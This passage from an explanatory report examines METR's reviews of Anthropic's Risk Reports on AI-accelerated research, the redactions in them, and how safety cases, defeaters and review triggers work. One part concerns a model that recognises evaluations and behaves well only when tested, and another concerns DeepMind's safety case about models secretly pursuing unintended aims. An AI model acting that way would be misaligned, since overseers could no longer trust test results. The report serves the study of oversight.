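METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict, though it would likely have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. By May there was more evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. So METR judged that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion without adequate support. It recommended that Anthropic run larger surveys with better questions, and report other kinds of evidence that might show a speed-up earlier. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

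By August the question was more pressing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, one week before the date the August report covers. Under that version, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

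In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

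A rate of 1.97 is practically the same as a rate of 2. If AI training scales up ninefold in an ordinary year, a rate of 1.97 means about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, and no one can measure the speed of AI research precisely enough to tell these apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because most people would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident it was below the threshold.

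METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July. It found that the evidence didn't justify ruling this out, but did not conclude that they had crossed it.

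### How firm is "twice as fast"?

Some of METR's evidence came from a larger investigation, which it published the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

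The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. As Brinsa reports, METR found that after October 2025 the scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. On the ninefold illustration, estimates of 1.1 and 2.9 correspond to about 11-fold and almost 600-fold growth in a year.

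METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the average pace over a period that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, so a doubling by METR's measure might be less than a doubling by the policy's.

Some evidence also supports the higher figures. The scores of Anthropic's newer internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once when Mythos arrived and then returned to its usual pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that you can argue for a single jump if you plot only the models Anthropic has released. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80%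 of the speed-up in October to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic staff reported a much bigger effect, estimating on average in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, argues that the figure is less absurd than it looks, because researchers' labor is only one input to progress and their experiments still have to wait for computing power. Using a simple economic model, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require making researchers roughly four to nine times faster at first, and perhaps ten times faster after several months, as the easier discoveries run out. These estimates depend heavily on the economic model's assumptions.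 Based on the public evidence, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November.

Anthropic soon agreed that the threshold was met, though on a narrower basis. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

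That wording treats the change as an update, because what Anthropic expected in November would not make its July verdict wrong. The policy allows an expectation to meet the threshold, but so did the policy in force in July. A company that estimates its rate at just under double the baseline, and produces a stronger model every few months, would need a good reason to expect the rate to stop there. If Anthropic already expected in July to reach double the baseline, and thought AI was a plausible cause, "not met" was wrong when it was published and the November statement is a late correction. Which reading is right depends on what Anthropic expected in July.

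### What each kind of check caught

Outside reviewers would probably not have found the filter gap. METR's May review covered only automated research, and anyone reviewing the biology section would have read that the classifiers were in place. Finding the gap required comparing the list of safeguards with the traffic passing through the system, and a reviewer would have needed internal access and some reason to be suspicious to do that. The missing logs made the comparison harder even for Anthropic.

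Anthropic's checks on itself were slow, however, and outside events prompted some of them. An outside tip exposed the stolen API key, and a rival's accident led to the review that found the 141,006 cases of open internet access. Anthropic published these failures despite a commercial reason to leave them out of its report, and says it did so partly because it wants other developers to look for the same gaps. According to Constantin, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic may therefore be the most careful of the large developers, even though a simple count of admitted failures would make it look the least careful.

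METR was better at finding places where Anthropic had claimed more than its evidence supported than it was at forecasting. Examples of such claims are the blank survey answer, the argument that ignored partial automation and the "not yet" in August. Finding them required someone competent, with no stake in the answer, to read the documents closely, but it didn't require discovering hidden facts about the models. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

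The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on the terms of the review. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review on those terms can test whether the report's argument is coherent, but it can do much less to establish whether the facts in it are true. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

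As another check, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft section on misalignment. The review took 24 minutes, and the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, which is more than Jurkovic and colleagues had. Constantin reports that the review called the section candid and largely faithful but made several criticisms. One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. The review began by acknowledging that an AI model has a conflict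 of interest in judging a report on whether models like it can be trusted. The criticisms are still useful because people at Anthropic could check them against the same records.

### What the redactions hid

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

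A reader can therefore examine the benchmark trend and dispute the 1.9 figure. But the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, on which the second half of the threshold depends, are missing. The analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again is also missing. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't see it. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

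Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. The safety argument has some merit, since a public list of the methods that doubled one company's pace would probably help its competitors do the same. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions protect its business and outsiders can't tell which motive explains each one.

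That reason doesn't explain every omission. Writing "about two" in August would have revealed no research methods, and in November METR published the figure of 1.97, calculated from the private report. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had to leave one incident out of the August report entirely. The review by Mythos 5 rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.

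The delay also mattered, because the public learned only on November 5 that the threshold might already have been crossed by July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. In that time Anthropic released several more models and, by METR's estimate, was making about two weeks of ordinary progress each week. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

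## How a discovered flaw spreads through a safety case

Whether a flaw changes a verdict depends mostly on what else supports the conclusion. The weakness of Anthropic's staff survey didn't change its verdict on automated research, because other evidence pointed the same way, but the gap in its biological filters led to a higher rating. The advantage of a safety case is that whoever writes it has to write down what supports the conclusion.

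### Claims, arguments and evidence

In one common notation, a safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is something people have observed, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. These parts form a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

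Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expand part of a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that if an AI system enables a new kind of attack, the developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- Monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
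- The system goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The steps add up to seven days only if nobody loses time between them, so the safety case includes a "side claim" that no time is lost. Each of the smaller claims also needs evidence. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill of the emergency procedure, and another side claim states that the drill resembled a real emergency.

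Many flaws turn up in side claims, even though these claims can look fussy. In this example, somebody finds evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The drill still succeeded, but its success is now only weak evidence about a real attack.

### How doubts travel upward

That discovery is an *undercutting* defeater, which breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a record of a real shutdown that took three days. Barrett and colleagues also list *undermining* defeaters, which cast doubt on the quality of the evidence, such as a finding that somebody falsified the drill's log. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat inadequate evidence as another form of undercutting.

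The developer knows after the rebuttal that a shutdown can take three days, but after the undercutting it doesn't know how long a shutdown takes, so one day could still be right. Barrett and colleagues therefore mark a claim as false if a confirmed defeater contradicts it exactly, and as unsupported if the defeater only casts doubt on it. An unresolved doubt also leaves the claim unsupported.

In both cases, every claim that depends on the damaged one becomes unsupported, up to the top-level claim. These claims may still be true. If a shutdown takes three days and monitoring and revision together take two, the developer still meets the seven-day limit but needs a new argument to show it.

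The damage stops where a claim has another route to the evidence. Suppose the company that hosts the system can cut it off within hours. The shutdown claim can then rest on the host, and nothing above it has to change. But if the host acts only when the developer's staff ask it to, the same hesitant staff could hold up both routes. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

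P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The gain is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim is true. Repeating a drill adds little, because after one success, a second is expected whether or not the staff would cope in a crisis.

Many safety cases have few alternative routes, because each step depends on *all* the claims below it. The seven-day fragment, which is only a small piece of a full case, has seven parts that need their own support: three pieces of evidence and four side claims. If the parts are independent, reaching 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

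These figures are better for comparing arguments than for deciding whether a system is safe. Multiplying confidences this way penalizes thorough authors, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence. Engineers also seem to distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

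### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer has a test that never flags a safe model, and believes the test catches 90% of dangerous ones. The new model passes the test.

Among 1,000 models like this one, about 100 would be dangerous. The test would catch 90 of those and pass the other 10, along with all 900 safe models. So 10 of the 910 models that pass would be dangerous, a 1.1% chance. If the developer's limit is 2%, it can release the model.

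Later, somebody finds that the test catches only 50% of dangerous models. Now 50 of the 100 dangerous models pass along with the 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 50 in 950, or 5.3%, chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20%, the chance is 80 in 980, or 8.2%. Both exceed the 2% limit, and the verdict fails at any catch rate below about 82%.

The discovery changes neither the model nor its test result. It weakens the support for the verdict without showing that the verdict is wrong, and at 5.3% the model is still probably safe. The developer could accurately announce that it no longer knows that the model is within its limit, but it would be inaccurate to call the model dangerous. The developer's next step is to run a better test, which the model will most likely pass.

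Whether a flaw changes the verdict also depends on the size of the margin. With a limit of 6%, the verdict would have stayed the same after the drop to 50%. Ratings in words, such as "very low", don't show how large the margin is.

Kaur (2026) gives the general rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀), where q₁ is the chance that the test flags a dangerous model and q₀ is the chance that it flags a safe one. Here q₀ is zero, so the starting odds of 1 to 9 shrink to a tenth of their value if the test is as good as the developer thought, but only to half or four-fifths with the lower catch rates.

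Kaur also shows that a clean result can be weak evidence about rare behavior. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, and a "dangerous" model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 while an "acceptable" model does so for one in 200. If the tested model gives no harmful answers, a 10% chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.8%. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the chance falls only to 7.9%. So a verdict about a rare harm may never have had much support from such a benchmark, even if the benchmark worked as its designers intended.

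A second test can protect the verdict. The one in the table also catches 90% of dangerous models, never raises a false alarm, and fails for reasons unrelated to the first test's failures. The last column shows the results of using the first test alone on ten models, each with the same 10% starting chance of being dangerous.

| Dangerous models the first test catches | Chance of danger after one clean result | Chance after a clean second test too | Expected dangerous models among ten cleared by the first test |
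|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 8.2% | 0.9% | 0.82 |

With the second test, the estimate stays under 2% even if the first test turns out to be worthless, because the second alone would lower it to 1.1%. But the tests have to fail for different reasons. If a model recognizes both as tests and behaves well in both, two clean results may be no stronger evidence than one. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it thinks it is being tested, any number of tests can reveal only that policy.

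### One flawed test, several models

If a developer used the first test to clear ten models, the discovery puts the estimated risk of all ten over the limit. At a catch rate of 50%, the expected number of dangerous models among the ten rises from about 0.1 to about 0.5. If the models are unrelated, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from 10% to 42%. Models from one company usually have a lot in common, so the dangerous ones may cluster, but this doesn't change the expected number.

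The error gets worse when one verdict is the starting point for another. Suppose model B closely resembles model A, so the developer starts from A's 1.1% instead of 10%. B also gets a clean result, which seems to bring its chance of danger down to 0.11%. If the test really catches 50%, A's figure should have been 5.3% and B's 2.7%. The developer underestimated the risk by a factor of about five for A and about 24 for B.

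Even 2.7% is probably too low. It assumes that the test's chance of catching a danger in B was independent of its result on A, but a test that missed a danger in A would probably miss the same danger in a closely related model. In the extreme case, B's clean result adds no evidence of safety, and B's figure is 5.3%, the same as A's. Anthropic relied partly on Opus 5.5's resemblance to Mythos 5.1 when it cleared Opus 5.5, so a flaw in the tests of Mythos 5.1 would matter for both models.

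### Recording dependencies in advance

To find every verdict that a flawed test has affected, someone has to trace forward from the test, but published reports mostly point backward from a verdict to its evidence. A search for the test's name would find models A and B, but it could miss model C, which the developer cleared because it resembled B. It could also miss a risk report that cites the good record of all three. Bloomfield and Rushby note that authors may establish a claim in one place and use it in many others, in which case the argument is no longer a simple tree.

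A useful record would therefore list, for every verdict, the exact versions of the model and the test, the testing software and settings, the assumptions, and any earlier verdicts it relies on. When one of these turns out to be flawed, someone can find every verdict that relied on it, then every verdict that relied on those, and so on until no new ones appear.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends also recording why a team dismissed a defeater, or doubt about a claim, and what it assumed in doing so. If the team dismissed a worry about model A because the test found no problem, it needs to reconsider that worry when the test proves unreliable. AI agents complicate this further because they may select or summarize the evidence themselves. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says safety arguments for such systems should track the evidence that AI tools generate, along with changed assumptions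 and events that invalidate a claim.

Reconstructing these dependencies afterwards is much harder. Staff leave, and logs may not exist, as Anthropic found with its filters. The people making the list will also know which verdicts would be damaging to lose. However, a record made in advance contains only the dependencies that somebody noticed. Anthropic hadn't thought of its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so such a record would probably have omitted them.

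When many verdicts are in doubt at once, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to hold up, would do the most damage and take the least effort to check. If a system is already in use, finding a real problem a week earlier can shorten exposure to it by a week.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that the developer connects to measurements of the running system and revises as new measurements come in. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) trace the idea to their earlier work, which linked monitoring to particular changes in the argument. In 2024, Cârlan and co-authors applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

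The usual tool is the *safety performance indicator*. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, defines this as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that the claim can also fail without the metric crossing the threshold.

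"Lagging" indicators count failures that have already happened, such as crashes, while "leading" indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, give a warning beforehand. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. For catastrophic risks from AI, they would be nearly useless because the first failure they count could be the catastrophe.

A leading indicator for Anthropic's filters might have been the difference between the number of exchanges the company's models handled and the number the filters read. An alarm for any large difference would probably have exposed the gap well before it reached 133 million exchanges, as long as the count of exchanges handled came from a system that the faulty flag didn't affect.

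Once an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They can then revise the safety case, restrict how the product operates, or change the product itself. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues mention restrictions ranging from lower speeds to grounding the whole fleet. For an AI model, the rough equivalents would be stricter filters, fewer users, or switching the model off. To test the indicators themselves, Ratiu and colleagues also suggest "meta-indicators" that count how often something goes wrong without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

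Software can do some of this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process in which an update, a new feature or a persistent alert triggers a review. The review starts from parts of the argument that the designers marked in advance, each with an estimate of the effort needed to produce its evidence again. Software reruns the checks that take little effort, and people handle the complex or high-impact ones. For an AI developer, rerunning a benchmark on a new model version is easy to automate, but deciding whether the benchmark still measures anything useful is hard to automate.

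In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) demonstrated live updating in simulated drives with a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones. Before the drives, the component had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. Their method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. As the system runs, software checks how often the detector misses too many nearby cones. Periods without violations gradually increase belief, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. The penalty is deliberately harsher than in ordinary statistics, where one more miss would lower the success rate only to 95.62%.

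The demonstration took place in a driving simulator, where the software tracks the position of every cone. An AI company has no comparable reference for checking millions of conversations, so it would often need another fallible AI to decide what counts as a violation. Nobody appears to have published a trial of live updating on a frontier model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other obstacles, including the volume of incoming evidence and the lack of common standards for handling it.

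### Assurance 2.0

Indicators detect problems that somebody thought to measure. *Assurance 2.0*, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, makes the search for other problems part of writing the case:

1. The authors break the main claim into smaller ones, using only five standard types of step. Each step should guarantee its conclusion, with the help of side claims where necessary.
2. They weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
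3. They search for defeaters and record what happened to each one. A separate team may also write a "countercase", which argues that the system is *not* safe.
4. Where a defeater holds up, they change the system or the argument. They list the doubts that remain and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The case is ready when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Later changes to the system or its surroundings can raise new doubts, which the authors then have to address.

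Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure for the second step that divides P(e | c) − P(e | not c) by P(e | c) + P(e | not c), where e is the evidence and c the claim. In the worked example, where c is "the model is safe", a clean result scores 0.82 if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, 0.33 if it catches 50% and 0.11 if it catches 20%. They mostly prefer rough judgments to numbers, though, and the question is useful without arithmetic. In one of their examples, engineers had checked a tool for grading test results only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check may be no evidence that the tool grades the new version correctly. AI developers who reuse automated graders from one model to the next could ask the same question.

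Software can help with the logic. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses an automated reasoning engine to analyze cases written this way. But people still have to decide whether a drill resembled a real emergency.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is the best trial of the method on a real AI system. It tests the method on Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to do so the model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that it lacked at least one.

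The reviewers gave counterexamples to the first half of that argument. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, so severe harm can get past ordinary oversight without it. The objection seems fair, and it damages the safety case even if every test of the model was accurate. The reviewers also found that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about performance on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

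The trial had limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in its release decision. They found the formal weighing of evidence useful as an exercise, but its results "were not directly useful". Bloomfield, who helped invent the method, was a co-author. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, during which a leading developer might release several models.

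### Confirmation bias and patching

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. For example, they could choose test tasks that happen not to reveal a dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues compare the remedy to a trial, in which the prosecutor's bias offsets the defense's. They cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to show that the system was safe.

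Recording doubts isn't enough, because authors can fill a case with feeble objections they know they can answer. *Defeater Cards* warns about these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A long list of resolved doubts is therefore weak evidence of a careful search unless outsiders contributed to it.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft highlighted this danger. They favor safety cases but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that requiring them works. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence, though people who have spent years writing them are hardly neutral.

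Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think much of the work on frontier AI has copied the form of a safety case without the engineering practice behind it. They say AI researchers tend to build the model first, then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Feakins et al. want developers to begin the safety case with the hazards, before training, and to continue it until they retire the model.

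This is also their reply to Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They explain how safety cases ought to work, but not what would make a company under commercial pressure write them that way. The Nimrod is an awkward example for them because British defense, whose standards they cite, already had long experience with safety cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

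Live updating can itself weaken a safety case, because when an indicator crosses its threshold, the quickest way to restore the main claim is often to loosen the threshold or add a convenient assumption. Each patch may look reasonable, but ten changes that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. Denney and Pai describe a similar problem in aviation called "practical drift". In their example, operators of a self-taxiing aircraft relax its safeguards in good weather to get more planes through. Nothing goes wrong, so everyone becomes more confident while the safety margin shrinks.

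A rule like the one Herd and colleagues use could add to this problem, because confidence grows during periods without violations, and a looser threshold produces fewer violations. Denney and Pai would compare the current level of risk with the level originally approved. They would still allow some relaxation, since some safeguards turn out to be stricter than necessary. But a developer that loosens a threshold would have to show that the total risk is still within the approved level, so ten small patches couldn't pass just because each was only slightly worse than the last.

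## When a settled judgment must be reopened

Good records can show which verdicts a flaw threatens, but somebody still has to decide to *reopen* those verdicts, which means formally reconsidering judgments that people had treated as settled. The rules for doing this matter a lot because the company that has to reopen a verdict would usually prefer to keep it.

### Expiry, schedules and triggers

A judgment with an *expiry date* lapses unless somebody renews it. For example, an American nuclear plant's first operating license lasts up to 40 years, and the owner must apply to renew it to keep operating after that. Under a *scheduled review*, somebody re-examines the judgment at fixed intervals even if nothing seems wrong, and it stays in force in the meantime. Under a *triggered review*, a specified event, such as an accident or a surprising test result, starts the reconsideration.

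Expiring licenses, scheduled reviews and triggers differ most in what happens when nobody acts. A plant has to shut when its license expires, so its owner has a strong reason to start the renewal on time. If a company skips a scheduled review or ignores a trigger, the old judgment stands. Outsiders can see that a review date has passed, but they may never learn that a trigger occurred.

Triggers can reopen a judgment quickly, but only if somebody notices the event. No trigger could have reopened Anthropic's February verdict on biological weapons while nobody had noticed the gap in its filters. A scheduled review might have caught the gap, but only if the reviewers had looked beyond the old argument. Giving judgments an expiry date works well for slow changes that no single event marks. But it can be harsh, since a harmless model might have to go offline just because its evaluators were late.

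### Reopening too readily or too late

Reviewing judgments too often takes time away from improving the tests. Anthropic learned this from its first policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months (or a fourfold increase in effective computing power), because the shorter one "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". Frequent reopening also makes verdicts less useful to customers. After enough false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

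If a company reopens a false verdict too late, people remain exposed to the danger for longer. Other verdicts may also come to depend on the false one, leaving more to correct later.

A simple rule for weighing these errors is to reopen a judgment when

p × h × t > c

where p is the chance that the judgment is wrong, h is the expected harm per month if it is, t is the number of months until the next scheduled review, and c is the cost of reopening it now. Suppose a review costs $200,000 and a wrong verdict would cause $1 million of harm a month. With six months to go, reopening is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3.3%. With one month to go, the chance would have to be above 20%. A company that reviews its verdicts often can therefore afford to ignore weaker warnings.

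This assumes that the review would find the error and that somebody would fix it immediately. For catastrophic risks, nobody can estimate h with much confidence, but it is large enough that even a small p could justify a review. The rule also explains why developers may reopen too few judgments. The developer pays for the review, while other people would suffer much of the harm.

### How stale a yearly judgment gets

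Some current rules require a company to review its safety framework, the document that sets out its thresholds and safeguards, only once a year. Suppose a company does this in January, when its best model has a 50% time horizon of four hours. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the company's best model would pass 16 hours, the point beyond which METR's current tests are unreliable, after about 262 days, and would reach about 28 hours by the next review. For the last three months of the cycle, the company would be relying on a framework written for much weaker models and would have trouble measuring the difference.

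That pace may already be out of date, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, their doubling time would fall to about 66 days, but this is only a rough illustration because METR's estimate is based on a different measure of progress.

| Time since the last review | Growth if horizons double every 131 days | Growth at twice that pace |
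|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 12 months | 6.9 times | 48 times |

A model with a horizon seven times as long isn't necessarily seven times as dangerous. The figures also describe a company's newest models. A judgment about a single model becomes outdated more slowly, because its weights stay the same and only the tools and prompts around it improve. But a framework has to cover whatever the company builds next, so a yearly review is probably too infrequent unless there are also triggers for earlier reviews.

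### Model Reports in the European Union

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed duties to reopen a judgment. Independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted it, and companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For each model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* explaining why those risks are acceptable.

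The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance as undermining its justification has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
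- People are using the model in materially different ways or building it into different systems.
- The model "or a similar model" has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the original tests, offer much better ones, or suggest for some other reason that the assessment is "materially inaccurate".

This list covers reasons to update a judgment, such as new tools, and reasons to correct one, such as flaws in the original tests. The Code rightly includes better test methods, because a company can't wait for somebody to prove the old result wrong before trying the new method.

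The deadlines are looser than the list of grounds for an update. A company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. If the company is changing the model, it has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It has five business days after confirming an update to give the AI Office access to it, so a company that takes months to decide what to write can still meet that deadline. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report.

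A company must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for each risk. Leading companies release models every few weeks, so many models may no longer be among their company's most capable by the time a scheduled update is due. The triggers still apply to those older models while people are using them.

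Signatories must also assess their overall safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. In every case, the company is the first to judge whether it has such grounds. The AI Office can request records of evaluations and key decisions, which would help it challenge a company that should have acted.

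### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was July 15, the full 30 days before publication. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, when the published judgments will be seven months old. That is long enough for time horizons to triple at METR's older doubling time of 131 days.

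Each report must review what has happened since the previous one. Anthropic must discuss notable cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described. If no earlier report reviewed a decision to use certain powerful models internally, Anthropic must also discuss that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since.

Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that a model it uses internally could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analyzed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

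Both triggers concern new models. The policy has no comparable deadline for when Anthropic discovers that an old judgment was wrong, and Anthropic reports departures from its described safeguards "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". The biological filters began covering the contractor platforms in April 2026, but the corrected rating didn't appear until August. A 30-day deadline for corrections would be an easy improvement, since Anthropic already accepts one for new models.

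Anthropic decides whether either trigger has occurred. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. After approving the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

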